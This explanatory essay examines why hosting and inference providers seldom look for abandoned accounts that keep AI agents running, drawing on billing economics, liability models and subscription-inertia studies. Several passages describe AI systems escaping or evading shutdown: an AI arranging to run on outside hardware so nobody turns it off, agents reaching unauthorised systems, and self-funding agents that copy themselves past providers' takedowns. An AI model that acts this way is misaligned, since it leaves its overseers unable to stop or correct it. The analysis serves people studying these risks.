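# Why hosting and inference providers seldom look for abandoned paying customers

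## What an abandoned paying customer is and who could notice one

An abandoned paying customer is an account at a hosting or inference provider that is still being paid for, although no operator watches or directs what it runs. The operator is the person or organisation that started the software and is responsible for it. Hosting providers rent out servers, virtual machines and web space, and inference providers run AI models and sell access to the outputs. Both usually charge customers automatically and can continue the service without hearing from them, so the software can keep running after its operator dies, changes jobs, loses a password or loses interest.

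An abandoned account usually matters little if it hosts a forgotten website, but it matters more if it runs an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent without an operator can keep writing to strangers, placing trades or spending money, and if it causes harm, there may be nobody to correct it or compensate the victim. The host could switch it off in minutes. Whether the host has a reason to look for it is partly an economic question, because an account that pays on time and bothers nobody appears to be a good customer.

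### What abandonment is easily confused with

Most software that runs with nobody watching does what its owner wants. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, who set up loops that test and repair code while they are away from their desks. Anthropic studied 998,481 actions by agents that use its Claude models, and the kinds of action it rated most autonomous included routine system health checks, cryptocurrency trades and meeting reminders. These are all unattended workloads (a workload is any job a customer runs on rented computing). They are not abandoned, because somebody outside the machine would mind if they stopped or went wrong.

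An abandoned agent is still working, whereas a dormant agent is enabled but no longer runs. A dormant agent is a security problem because it keeps its passwords and permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's access, which ends its current session, from de-provisioning it, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements. Revocation alone may leave the agent's registration and trusted links to other systems in place.

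Unlike an abandoned account, a hijacked one has someone directing it, though not its rightful owner. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester cited by Krebs on Security, warned that a badly configured OpenClaw installation can expose every credential the agent uses. An intruder could then impersonate the operator and copy data out in what looks like normal traffic. The owner of a hijacked account will often complain once the bill arrives. An abandoned account has no owner to complain, which presumably makes it attractive to hijackers too.

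A borderline case is an active company with one forgotten agent among a hundred useful ones on the same account. The agent is abandoned but the customer is not, so the host will see regular logins and prompt payment. Finding that agent is mostly the company's job.

These distinctions matter because the published numbers mostly measure dormancy. Arrakis Security, a security vendor with an interest in the problem looking large, examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts runs about every 90 days, so it can be among the 76% even when it is working as intended. The 180-day cut-off largely avoids that mistake.

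Neither figure counts abandoned agents that still run. Any in the sample would mostly be in the other 24%, among agents that looked healthy because they had run recently. The time of an agent's last run doesn't show whether a person is watching it. A dormant agent can also become an abandoned agent that runs. Arrakis found that outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers the agent without checking who sent the request.

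A survey by Rubrik, another vendor, has a similar limit. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that only 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders claimed full visibility of the agents in their organisations, and Rubrik's researchers suspected that even this figure was too high. But every agent in a firm can have an attentive owner even if the firm has no complete list of them.

No one appears to have published a count of abandoned agents that still run on paid accounts. The closest available figures are counts of idle servers, so the size of the problem is unknown and could be small.

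### How an agent outlives its operator

Suppose a developer rents a small virtual machine, a part of a physical server that works like a separate computer, for a fixed monthly fee. She installs an agent that reads a mailbox and replies to some of the messages. The agent uses a model run by an inference provider, which charges for each request. She then dies with her card still on file at both companies.

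The host charges the card every month, and the contract renews by default. If the agent crashes, or the host reboots the machine for maintenance, a small supervising program restarts the agent. Developers install these programs so that a service keeps running without them. A timer wakes the agent every hour. The companies' emails about price changes and security problems pile up in an inbox that no one opens, along with any complaints from people the agent has written to.

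An abandoned agent can stop running for several reasons. The card may expire, or the bank may learn that the developer has died and block it. The inference provider may also retire the model that the agent calls, so its requests fail. Many abandoned agents probably stop in one of these ways within a few years, though this is a guess without a count. If the developer has only resigned and the card belongs to the employer, the payments could continue much longer.

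A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay without a bank, since whoever or whatever holds the wallet's secret key can pay from it. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, describe three ways in which such an agent can lose its owner: the owner dies, the owner loses the keys, or the owner is an online collective whose members drift away. None of these makes a key expire, and a blockchain's rules don't distinguish a dead owner from an inactive one. The paper is design fiction built around an invented technical standard, dated 20 February 2035, which requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting developed the scenario by playing attackers and defenders in dialogue with language models. The paper is useful as a description of a mechanism, but it is not evidence that ownerless agents exist. It does cite a real project, Spore.fun, whose agents have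 held their own wallets and issued tokens to fund themselves since 2024. This shows that the payment arrangement exists, but not that anyone has abandoned one.

An agent might also earn its own upkeep, in which case not even a dead person's savings would run out. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out four levels of independence. At the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the money, and the agent stops when someone ends the process or cancels its credentials. The next level begins when the agent controls its own funds and expects to break even:

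$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The left side is expected revenue over some period, say a week, and the right side is the costs over the same period: model calls, outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition can continue even if its operator, as Qu and colleagues put it, "loses interest or disappears".

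The paper cites a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It also cites a model maker's claim that running an agent continuously costs about one dollar an hour, or $168 a week. Together, these figures suggest that an agent might be able to break even on narrow tasks, but they come from unrelated systems, and both are claims by interested parties. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They point to a 2025 test in which leading agents completed 2.5% of the freelance work they were given, though newer models may well do better.

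An agent that funds itself but runs on one host stops running when that host closes the account, whatever its balance. The paper calls this the choke point, and it is the important detail for a hosting provider. Up to the second level, a single company's decision whether to look for the agent can determine whether it keeps running. This changes at the third level, when the agent can copy itself to new machines faster than providers take the copies down. The fourth level adds the ability to rewrite its own code and tactics.

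### What each company can see

The host can see more than anyone else, including when someone last logged in to the account, how hard the machine is working, how much data flows in and out, and whether the bill is paid. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help control AI, notes that they already keep detailed usage records for billing and managing their equipment. It rates cutting off an account as highly feasible and already common. At the time of the study, however, cloud companies could not verify in detail what a workload did without looking directly at the customer's code or data. The study also focuses on very large customers who train or deploy the most advanced models, and deliberately excludes individuals and small firms from the scrutiny it proposes. An abandoned agent on a cheap virtual machine would be among the excluded customers.

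A long absence of logins is probably the host's best clue, but it is a weak one, because many competent customers set up a server, automate its updates and don't log in to the control panel for years.

The inference provider sees requests and payment. The requests contain the agent's instructions and often the material it is working on, but the provider may find it hard to connect them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had no reliable way to link separate requests to its public interface into sessions of agent activity. It estimated that 73% of actions had a human in the loop in some way, but the errors it found in its own checks were cases where the classifier had identified a human when there was none. A customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot observe it, so even a provider that interpreted every request correctly could not tell whether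 anyone still cares about the results. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent, which suggests that providers' limited visibility comes partly from the way they sell access and could improve.

The card issuer sees a merchant's name, an amount and a date. It may be the first company to learn that the cardholder has died, but it doesn't know that one of the monthly charges keeps an agent running. If the operator pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, there is no issuer, only a public record of transfers. One company may therefore know that the operator is dead, while another knows that nobody logs in and a third knows that requests keep coming.

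### How the account pays

What a provider gains or loses from an abandoned account depends on the form of billing.

| Billing | How money changes hands | After the operator has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Metered | The provider charges by use, such as hours of computing or units of text processed | Income continues while the agent works and shrinks if it goes quiet |
| Flat-rate | The provider charges a fixed fee per period, whatever the use | Income stays the same, and a quiet account costs less to serve |
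| Prepaid | The customer deposits money and use draws it down | Service ends with the balance, unless an automatic top-up refills it |
| Free | The customer pays nothing, usually within limits | The provider bears the cost and earns nothing |

The developer in the example paid a flat rate for hosting and by usage for model calls. If her agent gets stuck and stops sending requests, the inference provider loses its income from her, while the host earns the same fee for less work. With free accounts, the provider saves money by clearing out abandoned ones. These sums would still have to be weighed against the cost of a search and the cost of closing the wrong account.

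Metered billing can also warn a customer of a malfunctioning agent through a sudden jump in the bill. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour and disrupted the firm's live transactions. An abandoned agent that spends a steady $15 a month never causes such a jump, and even a jump is a useful warning only if someone reads the statement.

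### The worry and the claim

Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reported for the Associated Press on a summer of incidents in which AI agents had got into systems they were not supposed to reach. In the version Boston 25 News carried, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, imagined an AI system that arranges to run on an outside company's hardware. He said nobody would turn it off, because either it pays for its own service or "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there".

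Aguirre had in mind a system that escapes its developer, a more dramatic event than an owner's death. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replied in the same story that today's leading models need huge data centres, so few places could host a runaway copy. His objection is fair for the escape scenario but weaker for an abandoned agent, which doesn't need a copy of the model because it can run on a small rented server and buy model calls like any other customer. Aguirre's point about payment applies to both cases, since the provider keeps getting paid and no one on the paying side knows enough to cancel.

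The argument that hosting and inference providers have little incentive to step in has three parts. Providers earn money from abandoned accounts. Closing one is risky because it may be a false positive, meaning an active customer the provider mistook for an absent one. Providers also act mostly on complaints, so an abandoned agent that bothers no one can keep running.

Each part could be wrong on its own. Abandoned accounts might cost more in abuse and support than they bring in. Contracts and courts might protect providers so well that closing an account by mistake carries only trivial risk. Or providers might already search their paying accounts for absent operators without waiting for a complaint.

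## The economics of searching for abandoned accounts

To find abandoned accounts, a provider has to screen its customers, write to the ones it suspects and close the accounts of those who don't answer. All of this costs money, and the provider gains only if it would otherwise have paid for some of the harm. A provider that cares only about profit will search when

$$s \times H > C_{\text{screen}} + C_{\text{contact}} + M + W$$

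*H* is the harm the search prevents, and *s* is the share of that harm the provider would have borne. The costs are on the right: screening the accounts, contacting the owners of suspected abandoned accounts, the margin *M* the provider gives up on the abandoned accounts it closes, and the cost *W* of suspending live customers by mistake. Margin is what the provider keeps from an account's payments after the cost of serving it.

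The share *s* can be above zero even without a law. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, notes that internet access providers warn customers about malware infections even though they are immune from liability and the warnings raise their costs. It takes this as a sign that the industry enforces security norms informally. However, unlike an infected computer, which tends to cause problems for other networks, an abandoned agent may bother nobody.

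### A worked example

Nobody seems to have published the figures the formula needs, so the numbers here are invented to show how the costs interact. They are not estimates of any real company's costs.

Suppose a host has 1,000,000 paying accounts, of which 1,000 are abandoned. Each abandoned account would bring in another $360 of margin before it ended on its own, for example $10 a month for three years. Screening costs 2 cents an account, catches 90% of the abandoned accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the live ones. The host spends $5 contacting each flagged customer. No one replies for the abandoned accounts, and 5% of the flagged live customers don't reply either, perhaps because the message landed in a spam folder. The host suspends every account whose owner doesn't reply. Each wrongful suspension costs it $2,000 in refunds, staff time and lost business.

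| Cost | Calculation | Total | Per abandoned account found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1,000,000 accounts × $0.02 | $20,000 | $22 |
| Contact | 10,890 flagged accounts × $5 | $54,450 | $61 |
| Margin given up | 900 abandoned accounts × $360 | $324,000 | $360 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 499.5 live customers × $2,000 | $999,000 | $1,110 |
| Total | | $1,397,450 | $1,553 |

If finding an abandoned account costs about $1,550 and the host bears 10% of the harm such accounts cause, it will search only when the harm exceeds about $15,500 per account.

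The $360 is a cost to the host but not to society as a whole. When the host closes a dead developer's account, her estate keeps the money. Economists call this a transfer, and without it the search costs about $1,193 per account found. So if each abandoned account does, say, $5,000 of harm, a search would be worthwhile for society and the host still wouldn't run it. (This assumes that wrongly suspended customers lose nothing beyond the $2,000 that the host pays for, which is generous to the search.)

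### Wrongful suspensions and lost revenue

Wrongful suspensions make up 71% of the total cost in the example, and lost revenue 23%. Most of the cost arises because abandoned accounts are rare and the screening mostly flags live customers. Lost revenue, the popular explanation for why providers ignore abandoned accounts, is therefore the smaller part of the problem. A host that didn't care about the revenue would still need to expect harm of about $11,900 per account before it searched.

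Each live customer the host flags costs it an average of $100 in wrongful suspensions (5% of $2,000), while each abandoned account it closes costs it $360 in revenue. Wrongful suspensions therefore cost more than the lost revenue whenever the screening flags more than 3.6 live customers for each abandoned account it finds, and in the example it flags 11.1.

A host could lower that ratio by flagging only the clearest cases. If a stricter screen catches half of the abandoned accounts but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the live ones, the cost per account found falls to about $615, and lost revenue becomes the largest part of it. Lost revenue is also the largest part with the original screen if abandonment is ten times as common, making up $360 of a cost of about $483. The popular version may be right for a host with very accurate screening or a great many abandoned accounts, but such hosts are hard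 to identify without a count of abandoned accounts.

Halving the cost of screening would save only $11 per account found. Making suspension less disruptive would save far more. If the host pauses the machine without deleting anything, and the customer can restart it by logging in, a wrongful suspension might cost $200 instead of $2,000, and the total would fall from $1,553 to about $554.

### What the billing type predicts

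The margin *M* varies with the form of billing and can be negative, as it is for free accounts. The provider then saves money by closing the account, even if it bears none of the harm. Say a provider has 1,000,000 free accounts, 100,000 of them abandoned, and each costs $12 a year to keep. It uses the same screening as before, sends automatic emails at 5 cents each and loses only $50 when it closes a live account by mistake. The search costs about 53 cents per abandoned account found and saves $12 a year on each. Providers should therefore look for inactive free accounts and delete them.

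A flat-rate customer can also have a negative margin. If someone pays $20 a month and uses $50 of computing, the provider loses $30 a month. The provider has good reason to look for such heavy users, but they may not have abandoned their accounts. Rather than close their accounts, it can take the milder step of throttling them, which means slowing the service or capping their use. An abandoned agent stuck in a loop on a flat-rate plan may be throttled without the provider ever finding out that its operator is gone.

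A profit-seeking provider has a financial reason to leave idle flat-rate accounts alone. Their payments are the clearest example of income from inertia, when people keep paying for something they no longer value. The provider also has little reason to search for abandoned metered accounts, since an account with little use costs little to serve, even if it also earns little. The provider may react to a sudden jump in use, because it bills after the usage and the customer's card might not cover the charge.

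Prepaid accounts need less searching, unless automatic top-ups make them behave like metered ones.

These predictions assume that providers act only for profit, so they could fail where a provider has other motives, such as security or a legal duty to delete old data. Providers' inactivity rules are one way to test them.

### When capacity is scarce

The $360 in the example assumes that the machine sits idle after the account is closed. If another customer is waiting for it, the host loses only the difference between the two customers' payments. At equal prices it loses nothing, and the cost of the search falls to $1,193 per account found. Wrongful suspensions still cost as much as before, so a host that bears 10% of the harm would again need to expect about $11,900 of harm per account to justify searching. A chip shortage therefore weakens the host's financial motive for keeping abandoned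 accounts open but gives it little reason to look for them.

A host has more to gain from searching if prices have risen since the customer signed up. If an abandoned account holds a server with eight AI chips at $2 per chip per hour and new customers pay $2.20, reselling the server would bring in about $1,170 more a month. The search would then pay for itself in little more than a month if the other costs stayed the same. But mistakes would probably cost more, because a live customer who wrongly loses such a server may struggle to find another and will be angrier than the owner of a small website. The host may also be able to raise the old customer's price when the contract renews, and an absent customer is the least likely to object.

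The developer's small virtual machine puts almost no demand on AI chips, and removing it would free little capacity for the host to resell. Her agent's model calls do use scarce chips, but an inference provider short of capacity can limit every customer's request rate, which is simpler than working out which accounts still have an operator.

### Making the provider bear more of the harm

The law could make providers search more by raising *s*. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called this gatekeeper liability and defined it as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. He had in mind people such as accountants and lawyers, whose help corporate fraudsters often need, but a host also cooperates when it keeps a machine running.

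Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions that Kraakman set for using such liability:

- Practicable penalties cannot deter the misconduct, and the misconduct is serious.
- Private incentives to stop it are missing or inadequate.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

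Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, which here means live customers who lose their service.

Penalties cannot deter an operator who has vanished, and the worked example shows how weak a host's own incentive to search can be. The misconduct may not be serious, since many abandoned accounts probably harm no one. But hosts should be unusually reliable gatekeepers, because an abandoned agent has nobody to move it to another host, whereas an expelled fraudster can rent elsewhere the same day. The exception is an agent that can copy itself to new machines.

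Detection at reasonable cost is the hard condition to meet. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn away people who are bad in some simple way, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and influence the client's conduct. A host is set up to be a bouncer, and can check for an unpaid bill or a stolen card without knowing much about the customer. It would need something closer to a chaperone's knowledge to tell whether anyone still cares about an account. Zittrain notes that an online service that only removes material after a complaint acts more like a bouncer. Complaints are so useful to a provider because the person complaining has already done the detection for free and narrowed the search to one account.

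Some lawyers doubt that gatekeeper liability can be justified at all. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that, for corporate wrongdoing, it must deter at lower cost than liability for the individual and the company directly involved, and that this depends on many complex conditions. Gatekeeper liability is easier to justify when the operator is an individual who is dead or unreachable, since direct liability then deters nobody, than when the operator is a solvent company that forgot one of its agents.

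### Why a platform keeps harmful customers who pay

Kraakman's conditions leave open how much searching a platform would do without liability. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, work this out in a formal model. A platform sells access to two types of customer, safe and harmful, and cannot tell them apart without effort. (They call the customers "firms" and the people who get hurt "users".) Harmful customers gain more from access, but they impose costs on other people that exceed this gain. The platform sets a price and decides how hard to audit, meaning how much to spend on detecting and blocking harmful customers. Its profit is

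$$\Pi(e) = (1-e)\lambda(p-\theta_b w_p) + (1-\lambda)(p-\theta_g w_p) - c(e)$$

A share $\lambda$ of customers is harmful, and an audit of intensity $e$ catches a fraction $e$ of them at a cost of $c(e)$. Every customer who stays pays the price $p$. A harmful customer causes harm with probability $\theta_b$ and a safe one with the lower probability $\theta_g$, and the platform pays $w_p$ in damages each time harm occurs.

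A platform that blocks a harmful customer loses the price $p$ that the customer pays and avoids an expected liability of $\theta_b w_p$. It audits only when that liability exceeds the price, so a platform with no legal liability admits harmful customers and does no auditing. As a hypothetical example, suppose a customer pays $360 and has a 2% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. The expected harm is $1,000, so the platform will audit only if it has to bear more than 36% of the harm.

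In Hua and Spier's basic model, a platform without liability doesn't audit, even though the first bit of auditing costs almost nothing and no customers are wrongly suspended. Its only motive is to keep the revenue from customers it would otherwise remove. An extension of the model adds false positives, which weaken the incentive to audit further because the platform also loses the fees of safe customers it blocks by mistake.

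Hua and Spier find that if harmful customers can pay for the damage they do, holding them fully liable keeps them away, and platform liability is unnecessary. The problem is customers who are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay for the harm they cause or that no lawsuit can reach them. People who can escape liability take too little care and do too much of the risky activity, a classic result that Steven Shavell published in 1986 and Spier (2023) summarises.

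The platform might hope to drive out harmful customers by raising its price. Whether that works depends on how much of the harm those customers expect to pay for themselves. Hua and Spier put the dividing line at

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\alpha_b - \alpha_g}{\theta_b - \theta_g}$$

where $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_g$ are what access is worth to a harmful and a safe customer. Suppose it is worth $460 to the harmful customer and $360 to the safe one, and the safe one has a 0.2% chance of causing the same $50,000 of harm. The line is then at about $5,560. A harmful customer who would have to pay less than that after an accident is willing to pay more for access than a safe customer, so a higher price drives the safe customers away first. Only auditing can remove the harmful ones.

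The model also covers people who never chose to deal with the harmful customer, such as strangers who get emails from an abandoned agent. On a shopping site, buyers who expect bad products pay less, which gives the site a commercial reason to remove bad sellers. But strangers pay the host nothing, so it loses no sales when they get hurt.

### The vanished operator as an extreme case

An ordinary judgment-proof customer may have no money to pay damages, but he can still respond to a warning, a threat of prison or the loss of his account. An operator who has died cannot respond, and one who has lost interest may never see the warning. Raising the damages they owe cannot make them more careful, because they are no longer deciding how careful to be. Raising the price doesn't make them leave either, because the provider keeps charging their cards and the customers who cancel are the ones who read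 their bills.

Hua and Spier argue that platform liability can be useful even if auditing cannot detect anyone, because a liable platform will raise its price, which deters some harmful customers. A higher price doesn't deter operators who are already gone. A deposit collected at sign-up could at least compensate victims later, though it would hardly deter someone who doesn't expect to die or lose interest.

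Liability can't deter a developer who has died, but her estate may be able to pay damages. An employer that forgot one of its agents may also have the money to pay, and holding it liable gives it a reason to keep a list of its agents. The case for making the host pay is strongest when the operator has left neither money nor a successor.

Hua and Spier find that a platform should often be liable for less than the full uncompensated harm. A fully liable platform would audit too much, because it ignores what harmful customers lose when it blocks them. In the example with the $460 customer, the best level of liability is $45,000 of the $50,000. A vanished operator loses nothing when her account closes, and her estate saves the fee. Blocking her prevents $1,000 of expected harm, but a fully liable host would gain only $640, because it would lose $360 in earnings. So the model's reason for reducing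 the host's liability doesn't apply to accounts that really are abandoned. The remaining reason to reduce it is that the host may mistake live customers for abandoned ones.

Other economists are less confident about platform liability. Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, finds that liability is less likely to benefit consumers when sellers are judgment-proof, although one of its benefits is that it pushes platforms to invest in screening such sellers. Part of the concern is that sellers invest less in safety when platforms are liable. This matters little here because an absent operator already invests nothing in safety.

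The form of the liability matters as well as its size. Some legal protections last only while the host is unaware of illegal content. Hua and Spier cite *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) for the point that the European Union's version gives platforms "perverse incentives" not to monitor. Under such a rule, a host could lose its protection because of what a search finds, which gives it another reason not to search.

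### The risk of dropping harmless customers

The main objection to gatekeeper liability is that it leads providers to remove too much. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, argues that an internet provider will do this if it has to pay for all the harm its customers cause, because it doesn't capture the full value of what they do. His example is Yale University, which the rock group Metallica sued in April 2000 because students were using its network for Napster, a music-sharing service. Yale, which faced the legal risk, blocked Napster immediately afterwards, although much of the loss fell on the students.

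The same could happen to people who run unattended workloads on purpose. Suppose a customer never logs in but still uses a server that is worth $5,000 to her and earns the host a $360 margin. If the host expects to pay $500 for harm the server might cause, it gains by dropping her, but her loss would be far larger than the host's gain.

In the worked example, a host that bore all the harm would search only when the harm exceeded $1,553 per account found, because it counts its lost revenue as a cost. The social cost is $1,193, so the host would search too little. But the $1,193 leaves out any losses to wrongly suspended customers that the host doesn't pay for. If those losses exceed about $650 per suspension, a fully liable host would search too much. A small shop that goes offline for a few days could easily lose that much. Full liability could therefore be worse than the objection's critics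 allow, even though no one would miss the accounts that really are abandoned.

In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, a paper on liability for viruses and other malicious code, Lichtman and Posner (2004) reply that Hamdani has misdescribed the problem. They point out that any seller who charges close to cost gains little from one more customer, and that most buyers value a product at more than its price. They see the real problem as the benefit that internet subscribers bring to others, such as merchants and friends, who don't pay for the subscription. They would keep those subscribers online with a tax break or another subsidy. Restaurants also bring trade to neighbouring shops, but nobody suggests that cities should stop enforcing the health code in return.

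The subsidy argument makes sense for internet access in general but helps less with the customer whom a host is about to drop. A footnote in the same essay mentions a more direct answer, that providers could raise prices to capture more of the service's value to customers. A host could charge extra for unattended service, and the customer with the $5,000 server would gladly pay. But the abandoned account would be charged too, so the host could not use the higher price to tell the two apart.

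Hua and Spier conclude that false positives call for more platform liability, which seems to be the opposite of Hamdani's result. They differ because they make different assumptions about prices. In Hua and Spier's model, when customers are very judgment-proof, the platform charges safe customers everything that access is worth to them, so it bears the whole loss when it blocks one by mistake. Hamdani assumes that the provider captures only part of that value. His assumption looks closer to ordinary hosting, where competition keeps many plans cheap and a $10 server may support a whole business.

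The objection is weaker for abandoned accounts because a live customer can easily clear herself. Someone accused of piracy may need a lawyer to prove that a file was legal, but someone suspected of being absent only has to answer a message. However, the developer's agent answers some of her email and might well assure the host that everything is fine, so the host needs a check that the agent cannot pass for her. A login that requires her phone would be safer.

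Hamdani proposes three ways to keep liability without the excess. The first is to make the provider strictly liable but lower the penalty. He thinks this works only for providers that lose money on each removal, such as auction sites that charge commission. A host also loses a fee when it closes an account, but the fee may be tiny compared with the customer's loss. The second is to regulate the contract between provider and customer, for instance by requiring a second contact at sign-up. The third is for the state to set the level of monitoring, by regulation or through negligence law, under which a provider is liable only if it took too little care.

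A monitoring standard would suit abandoned accounts well. It might require a host to write to the customer and the second contact after two years without a login, wait 90 days, and then pause the machine in a way either of them could reverse. A host that had followed these steps would not be liable for an abandoned agent it missed, so it would have no reason to drop other customers as a precaution. The periods would be hard to choose, because if they are too short, the host will pause many servers that their owners are content to leave alone, and if they are too long, an agent could do harm for years before anyone has to check on it.

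## Payment and server records of customers who have stopped watching

The worked example is based on the assumptions that payments from an abandoned account continue for years and that live customers who answer the host's message stay with the host. The closest evidence is economists' measurements of how long people keep paying for other subscriptions they no longer want, and engineers' counts of servers that run without doing any work.

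### Card replacement as a forced choice

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a large US payment card network to study ten subscription services between August 2017 and December 2021. They could not name the services, which included entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers.

When a card expires or gets lost, the subscriber usually has to give the merchant the new card's details. Subscribers who do nothing that month usually lose the subscription, which would have continued in an ordinary month. If people kept paying only because they still wanted the service, a new card should make little difference to how many of them leave.

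About 23 million accounts had paid at least one of the services and had their card replaced exactly once between July 2018 and January 2021. Einav and colleagues kept only subscriptions where the new card came exactly 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up, and only accounts with at least one transaction in each of 25 months, which left 870,358 subscriptions. They then dropped the first month of each subscription, because it often looked like a trial, and ended with 635,021 subscriptions.

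In the two months around a card replacement, the services lost an average of 8% of their original subscribers per month, compared with 2% in other months, so the extra loss was about 12 percentage points in total. The period covers two months because the data don't show exactly when the new card arrived. One service lost more than 30% of its subscribers.

Some people may have moved their subscriptions to another card while they waited for the new one. Card use fell from 44.2 transactions a month to 36.8 but was back to 42.1 two months later, and purchases of groceries and petrol recovered almost completely, so people had not stopped using their cards. Someone could still have moved a single subscription, which Einav and colleagues could not check because they could not link different accounts held by the same person.

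### Forgetting to cancel or avoiding the effort

The same drop could mean that subscribers had forgotten the service or that they found cancelling too much trouble. Einav and colleagues built a model of each. In both, $v_t$ is what the service is worth to a subscriber in month $t$, minus its price, and it changes over time:

$$v_t = \rho v_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\rho$ is how much of last month's value carries over, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random change.

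In the inattention model, a subscriber makes an active choice in any given month with probability $\lambda$, and cancels if $v_t$ is below zero. Otherwise the subscription renews. A subscriber whose payment card is replaced always makes an active choice. The average estimate of $\lambda$ is 0.18, so a typical subscriber makes an active choice every five or six months. The estimates range from 0.04, or about one active choice every two years, to 0.50.

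In the switching-cost model, subscribers pay attention every month, but changing anything takes effort $\kappa$. They cancel in an ordinary month only if $v_t$ is below $-\kappa$. When their card is replaced, staying takes the effort instead, so they renew only if $v_t$ is above $\kappa$. Suppose $\kappa$ is $5 and the service costs $10. Someone who values the service at $7 stays in an ordinary month and leaves when the card changes, and so does someone who values it at $12, which is more than its price. A forced renewal can therefore drive away customers who still want the service, which cannot happen in the inattention model.

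The two models fit the data about equally well. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, though they call their evidence circumstantial. Some of the switching costs they estimate are implausibly large.

To measure how inertia affects revenue, they simulated ten years of subscriptions to each service with and without it. They also simulated a rule that makes subscribers choose again at regular intervals. The yearly figures in the table are based on their average results.

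| | Inattention model | Switching-cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra revenue from inertia | 87% | 120% |
| Range across the ten services | 14% to 230% | 17% to 259% |
| Share of the extra revenue removed by a choice every year | about 23% | about 23% |
| Share removed by a choice every six months | 45% | 48% |

The effect of inattention varies widely between services. In the inattention model, subscribers to the service that gains most stay for 14.2 months on average, compared with 3.9 months if they were fully attentive. At the service that gains least, subscribers who would eventually cancel stay for 23.8 months instead of 20.4.

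The averages could also be too low, because some merchants receive new card details automatically, so their customers never have to choose whether to keep subscribing. If a new card prompts only half of subscribers to choose, the average gain in the inattention model rises from 87% to 208%.

### The cost of reminding live customers

If subscribers had to choose every six months whether to renew, the average seller would lose between a fifth and a quarter of its revenue from existing subscribers. Most of that money presumably comes from living people who would be glad to stop paying. This matters to a host because searching for absent operators also reminds living customers that they have an account.

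The worked example left this out. In it, the host wrote to 9,990 live customers, and about 9,490 replied. Suppose 10% of those who reply cancel, and each would otherwise have brought in another $360 of margin. This adds $380 to the cost of each abandoned account the host finds, raising it from $1,553 to about $1,933, and lost revenue goes from 23% of the total to 38%. If about 20% cancelled, lost revenue would cost the host as much as wrongful suspensions.

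The popular explanation, that hosts don't want to lose the money, is therefore stronger than the original example suggested. But the 10% is invented. The extra loss of 12 points at card replacement makes 10% look possible, but a subscriber who does nothing after getting a new card is dropped, while a customer who gets a reminder stays unless they cancel.

Einav and colleagues suggest that sellers of digital services might have to ask for renewal only when an account has been dormant for some time, which would spare most active customers the request. For hosting, though, the rule would have to count only human activity, because a working agent keeps an account busy after its operator has gone.

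### How subscribers differ from absent operators

The study excludes business and prepaid cards, so it doesn't cover employers whose cards keep paying for a former employee's agent. It also covers only consumer services. In hosting, many customers leave a server alone on purpose, so inattention is weaker evidence that the service has no value to them.

An inattentive subscriber is also alive and can come back. About 20% of the accounts that left a service for two months or more returned within the 25 months. The sample includes only accounts with a transaction every month, so it leaves out most people who could not return. If a cardholder had died and the subscription had lapsed with the old card, the transactions would have stopped and the account would have been excluded.

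In the inattention model, a dead operator has a $\lambda$ of zero, meaning no chance of making a choice in any month. Suppose 100 customers are paying for servers they don't want, of whom 95 are inattentive and 5 are dead. If the inattentive customers have the average 18% chance of making a choice each month, fewer than one of them will still be paying after two years, along with all five dead customers if their cards still work. With the lowest attention in the study, about 31 of the 95 would still be paying.

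How long an unused account has been paid for can help a host rule out forgetfulness, but it doesn't show whether the customer is absent or is content to leave the server unattended.

### Customers who expect to forget

Einav and colleagues took the set of subscribers as given. In *Discussion*, a set of slides about their paper, Strulov-Shlain argues that this overstates what sellers gain from inertia if customers foresee it and have alternatives. More people would subscribe if they were less likely to get stuck, and in theory inertia could even lower a seller's revenue. He guesses that firms keep automatic renewal anyway because it is the industry norm and because the loss of customers takes time to affect revenue.

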